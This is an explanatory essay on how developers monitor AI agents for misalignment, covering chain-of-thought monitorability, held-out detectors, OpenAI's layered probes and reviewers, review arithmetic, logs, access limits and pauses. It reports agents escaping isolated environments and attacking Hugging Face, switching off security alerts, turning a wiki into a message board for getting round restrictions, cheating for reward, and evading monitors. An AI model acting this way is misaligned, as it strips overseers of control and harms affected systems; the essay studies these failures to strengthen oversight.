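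OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessors. Financial Express notes that it also drew roughly half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, and was better at resisting manipulation. The lower monitorability and the drop in flags may be related. To the extent that the flags came from monitors that read the model's reasoning, the drop could mean that there were fewer faults or that the faults were harder to see.

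The causes are not settled either. The March study found that a common form of reinforcement learning sharply reduced models' control over their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported that reinforcement learning can increase that control, as can training on text that other models wrote. They call control over reasoning an imperfect stand-in for how well a model can be monitored, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. The institute is a little more hopeful about monitoring in general. It still considers monitors useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

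### Keeping some detectors out of training

The main remedy is to keep some detectors out of training, so that training can't directly select for faults those detectors miss. Leike planned to do this with the validation checks at OpenAI, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it for the most informative and most easily spoiled sources of evidence, especially chain of thought.

Suppose the developer in the example of the 100 faults has a second detector that catches half of all faults, whether obvious or hidden. Before training, it catches 50 faults and the first detector catches 74. After one round of training against the first detector, 26 faults remain, of which the second detector catches 13 and the first only 9. Because the second detector still catches half of all faults, the developer can work out from its 13 flags that about 26 are left.

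This works only if the two detectors have different blind spots. If the second had the same ones as the first, its catch rate would also have fallen to 35%, even though training never used it. Taylor likewise says that the sources developers hold out should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources they train on. Two language models that read the same transcripts may well not meet this condition, because such models often make the same mistakes.

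A developer that holds back its best detector from training gives up its best training signal. When the detector finds a fault, staff can't simply penalise whatever it flagged. They have to find and correct the cause, such as a set of tests that rewarded cheating, which is slower and sometimes fails. Baker and colleagues used the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by leaving reasoning alone. Reasoning that nobody has trained to be presentable may contain things a company would not want its customers to read, so the company has to hide or summarise it. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, but they take more computing power. A competitor that accepts none of these disadvantages may have the better product for a while.

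The separation between detector and training can also fail, most obviously through the developer's own decisions. Suppose a held-out detector flags 90% of bad models and never flags a sound one, and the developer retrains and retests until a model passes. If half of all attempts produce a sound model, only about 9% of the models that pass are bad. But if the fault is hard to fix and only one attempt in twenty succeeds, about two-thirds of the models that pass are bad, because bad models get many chances to pass. The developer has selected for models that the detector misses, even without training on its verdicts. Developers should therefore count their attempts and treat a pass on the tenth as much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

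Training can also change a model's written reasoning indirectly. The same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look harmless may make the reasoning look more harmless. Later models trained on text from earlier ones pick up their patterns of behaviour, and published descriptions of a detector can end up in the next model's training data. A developer can reduce some of these effects by keeping records of what went into training and by not publishing the details of every check.

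Keeping a detector out of training does not prevent the losses in detection that come from models becoming more capable. Pachocki and colleagues found that models that predict text better before any further training also solve more problems without written reasoning. A chain of thought that was never penalised can therefore become less informative from one model to the next. The developer has to measure the held-out detector's catch rate again on each new model, using faults that the model did not meet in training. Taylor suggests that the developer also forecast how long the properties behind its safety claims will last.

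## How machines and people can divide the checking

No developer can afford to have people, or even its best AI model, examine everything its agents do. The usual compromise is *layered monitoring*. A cheap detector screens all the activity and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more expensive one, which passes whatever still looks suspicious to people. If either detector misses bad behaviour, people never see it.

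### Four automated layers and a person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system with four automated layers. According to NDTV Profit, they work like this:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, screen the activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms in return.
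2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and use of tools. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
3. An investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. It can reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. Some investigators look for security incidents that need a quick response, others for behaviour that researchers should study.
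4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents.

A person does the final check. Where OpenAI has turned on urgent alerts, these usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some also pause the affected work automatically.

This arrangement partly addresses the doubt about trust, because the probes, which have no aims, check the most activity. Its weak point is that if a reviewer or investigator wrongly dismisses a case, it may never be checked again.

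The probes can also miss bad sessions. OpenAI is still finding out whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), so it sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes let through. If the probes missed two bad sessions a day, that sample would include one about every ten days. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding work skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

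OpenAI keeps these monitors out of training, as the UK AI Security Institute's researchers recommend. A monitor's flag does not change the model's reward, so successful cheating is still rewarded until staff fix the cause.

OpenAI runs a different version for customers who use its most capable models, and this version does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's reviewers. Where the software allows it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. The user then makes the final check, possibly after approving hundreds of harmless requests that week.

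### What monitoring costs

A developer that uses one AI model to review everything another does has to pay to run both. If a careful review costs a tenth as much as the session it examines, reviewing every session adds 10% to the bill. If a nearly free probe first selects a tenth of the sessions for review, the reviews add only about 1%.

*AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that probes can resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a language model that does the same job. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use systems of this kind that start with a probe. There is some evidence that probes can also recognise an agent's misconduct, which is a different task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies attempts to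 get a reward by cheating, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internals, so independent tests would be useful.

Spending less on the later layers of checking can lead to more missed faults. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol.

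### How much OpenAI's tests prove

OpenAI tested the expanded system on the recorded activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment. In the real incident, they breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

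These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. OpenAI expanded the system after studying this attack, so the replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle one that looked different. The agents in a recording also can't react to anything staff do. The comparison with July overstates the new system's advantage. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluation in which the attack began, so some of the improvement comes simply from monitoring that kind of work at all.

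Somebody also has to read an early alert. OpenAI says that false alarms prevent it from calling staff at all hours for every kind of work. It calls staff at night only for alerts from its most advanced training runs. Alerts for most other work reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off urgent alerts for internal coding. The July attack began in an evaluation rather than a training run. If working hours are nine to five on weekdays, an alert that arrives just after five on a Friday goes unread for almost 64 hours, about twice the warning time that the replay gave.

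The September incident is better evidence because the system was monitoring a live model, which had reached the internet during training from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Business Today, but OpenAI took far longer to stop the run. One success isn't enough to estimate the system's catch rate, which OpenAI has not published.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. These outside researchers found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Diario TI adds that about 10% of the internal coding activity that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI has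 elsewhere put its coverage of such activity at about 99.9%, though the two figures may refer to different periods. The findings show why a company should have somebody else test its coverage.

OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR and Redwood did not verify the fixes or assess the later expansion. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

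### The arithmetic of rare faults

Layers of checking are necessary mainly because serious faults are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete one million sessions a day, of which 10 are bad. A first screen catches 99% of the bad sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces about 1,000 false alarms a day and 9.9 true ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, a day's alarms take 84 hours, which is a day's work for ten or eleven people.

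Now add a second screen that examines only the flagged sessions and passes on 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones:

| Stage | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Human review at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 83,000 hours |
| After the first screen | 9.9 | 1,000 | 84 hours |
| After the second screen | 9.4 | 20 | 2.5 hours |

One person can now review everything in a morning, and about one alarm in three is real. That proportion should also help keep the reviewer alert, since people look less carefully when they almost never find anything.

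Running the screens in sequence lowers the catch rate, because the second screen receives only the sessions that the first one flags. Together they catch 0.99 × 0.95, or 94%, of bad sessions, which is less than either catches alone. Over a year with 3,650 bad sessions, they miss about 217. The company could instead run both screens on every session and follow up whatever either one flags. If their errors were independent and their rates stayed the same, they would miss only about two bad sessions a year, but people would have to spend 1,750 hours a day on review.

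The time saved also depends on the second screen's errors being independent of the first's, and they may well not be. The 1,000 harmless sessions that reach the second screen already looked suspicious to the first, perhaps because an agent was testing a security tool with permission, and they may look suspicious to the second for the same reason. If the second screen flags 20% of them instead of 2%, people have about 209 cases to read, which takes more than 17 hours. A developer therefore needs to measure the second screen's false alarm rate on sessions that the first screen has flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary sessions will be too low.

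People can learn almost nothing about the catch rate from the size of the queue. If the first screen caught only half of the bad sessions, people would still receive about 1,000 false alarms and be just as busy. A short queue is equally ambiguous. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor examined tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity for people to review, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and none at the highest level. People can easily handle that load, about seven alerts a day. But the agents may have done nothing very serious in those sessions, or the monitor may have failed to recognise it.

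### What people learn from reading at random

Random reading seldom turns up rare faults, and a clean sample also proves less than one might expect. If a share *p* of all sessions is bad, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains none of them is:

(1 − *p*)^3000

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So if a reader finds no faults in 3,000 sessions, the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.1%. After *n* clean sessions, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

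With a million sessions a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 bad sessions a day, a hundred times as many as in the example. Reading the sample takes 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person. To bring the limit down to 10 bad sessions per million, people would have to read 300,000 sessions without finding a fault, which would take thirteen people about a year. These limits assume that readers recognise every fault, and they double if readers notice only half.

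People get more out of the same effort if they sample the sessions where agents could do the most damage. Suppose only 1% of sessions, or 10,000 a day, involve agents that can change systems that customers depend on. If people check 3,000 random sessions from this group and find no bad behaviour, the company can be confident that the group has no more than about 10 bad sessions a day. It learns nothing about the other 99% of sessions, but the agents in those can do less damage.

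The sessions that the second screen dismissed are another good place to look. In the example, it dismisses about 980 a day, and about one in 2,000 of these is bad, compared with about one in ten million of the sessions that the first screen let through. Someone who reads 100 of the dismissed sessions a day will find a bad one about every three weeks, but could read sessions that the first screen let through for a whole career and find nothing.

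That comparison holds only if the first screen catches 99%. If the screen misses a whole class of faults, every session with such a fault is in the pile it let through. The company could plant known faults to measure the screen, but this tests only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. Reading a random sample of the pile is slow, but people might notice a fault that nobody had imagined, provided it is common enough to appear in the sample.

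### Logs and limits

Some checks need no AI judgement. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, would rather rely less on AI monitors, according to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*, because an agent that suspects another AI system is watching might try to trick it. He prefers detailed records of what an agent does, which people can search with ordinary software. He thinks much of what went wrong at the laboratories came from poor basic security, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its agents' network traffic closely enough. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, says little of this is new to security specialists.

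Willison's argument is strong for faults that leave a clear trace. A program that lists every connection an agent makes has no aims, and the agent can't talk it into excusing a fault. The program works equally well when a model writes down less of its reasoning, as the newest models do. It can also have very few false alarms. If a test environment should have no contact with the internet, any contact is a fault, and nobody has to judge what the agent intended.

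Access limits go further than recording an act, because they prevent it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists containment in isolated environments as the measure for the research stage, and close monitoring once staff use a model internally. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* also describes stricter isolation and continuous monitoring.

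Limits on AI agents tend to fail where the developer has allowed an exception. OpenAI explains that it cut off internet access for some tasks but let its agents use an internal service to install software packages. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in the July incident, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in that service. A developer therefore needs logs as well as limits, and has to keep the logs where the agents can't change them.

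Alerts need the same protection. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this included notifications from the monitoring system, so it switched off security alerts. A better-aligned agent might have understood the instruction, but removing the agent's permission to change the alerts would have stopped it from switching them off even if it misunderstood.

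Logs and limits cannot measure the quality of work that an agent has permission to do. An agent that hides a flaw in a program it is supposed to edit makes no forbidden connection, and neither did the laboratory agent that measured one fruit fly instead of the whole group. Catching such faults requires a reviewer that understands the work, often an AI system. Limits also hinder research, since OpenAI points out that blocking an action prevents staff from learning what the model would otherwise have done.

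People outside a company can sometimes find what its own systems missed. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a message board for getting round restrictions and made about 15,000 edits to it. Two outside researchers found the edits by searching the internet. The incident dated from May, and OpenAI knew of it but had not disclosed it.

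### Slowing the agents down

People can also keep up by making agents wait for approval before they do anything irreversible. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions an hour, and no one could sensibly approve each of them. But if only one action in a thousand is irreversible, the agent requests approval about once every 80 minutes. The person then has time to examine the request and some reason to think it matters.

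It is hard to decide which actions a person should check. A fixed rule can cover the obvious ones, such as payments, publication and the deletion of data that has no backup. An AI classifier has to sort the rest, and it can be wrong. Cadena 3 describes Watcher, a product that Apollo Research released in February 2026, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run. A quick general check flags some actions, and a stronger monitor then examines those. The monitor can request a person's approval, or refuse the action and explain why.

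Companies can also reduce the number of irreversible actions. If a system keeps deleted files for thirty days, deletion no longer needs approval, and the delay does not slow the agent down. This does not help when each step in a harmful series looks harmless alone, as did the note that began the message board in OpenAI's systems.

An automatic pause is useful when people can't react in time, as in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The price of a heavily traded contract on American shares fell by more than 5% in under five minutes as automated traders rapidly sold to one another. The exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. According to a joint report that two American market regulators published that September, buyers returned during the halt, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The exchange had chosen the rule for halting in advance, so nobody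 had to understand the crash within those five seconds.

The halt applied to only one contract, however. Many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades, but data theft can't be undone that way. Five seconds was enough only because the missing buyers could return on their own. An AI agent paused for five seconds will probably resume the same plan, so the pause has to last until a person, or at least a reliable investigator, has decided what to do.

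OpenAI is working on a pause of this kind. Diario TI reports that the system would stop the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. In the September incident, an agent acting every five seconds could have taken about 2,000 actions before the run ended. If an alert had come after 15 minutes and the system had stopped the agent 30 minutes later, it could have taken at most 540. Stopping it as soon as the alert came would have cut that to 180. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

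A company can use such pauses more readily when a false alarm does little harm. In the example with a million sessions, pausing every session that the first screen flags would interrupt one harmless session in a thousand, usually just until the second screen finishes. That seems a minor disruption. But a false alarm that stops a large training run leaves thousands of expensive chips idle. Stopping an agent halfway through a change can also do damage, so the company has to plan where it can safely stop the agent.

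### Slowing development

Slower agents give people more time to check each action, and slower development gives them more time to learn how well their detectors work on each new model. They need to keep learning this because catch rates go out of date. OpenAI says that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

OpenAI has tried this on a small scale. In August 2026, it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. After the September incident, it paused training of its most advanced models again for 11 days, resuming on 1 October.

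Another model reached the internet the month after the August pause, so containment was still unreliable. But OpenAI noticed that escape within 15 minutes, whereas in July it took nine days to discover the attack on Hugging Face. The extra monitoring is a likely reason for the faster detection, though the two incidents differed in other ways.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported in September that even the executives driving AI's growth were asking for help to monitor its risks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes the essay as a call for stronger safeguards and international coordination. About a day after the essay appeared, according to The Stack, OpenAI announced that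 it would release GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessors, to selected customers and paying subscribers within days.

One objection to slowing down is that a pause delays useful products and the AI systems that Carlsmith and others hope will help with safety research. This is a good reason to give a pause a definite purpose, such as reaching a tested catch rate on the new model, so that people know when it should end. It is a weaker argument against pauses of a week or two, which OpenAI has shown a leading company can manage.

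Competition is the more serious objection, because a less careful rival may overtake a company that slows down alone. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Pachocki's call for coordination addresses this problem, but companies that agreed to slow down would also need a way to check that their rivals had done so.
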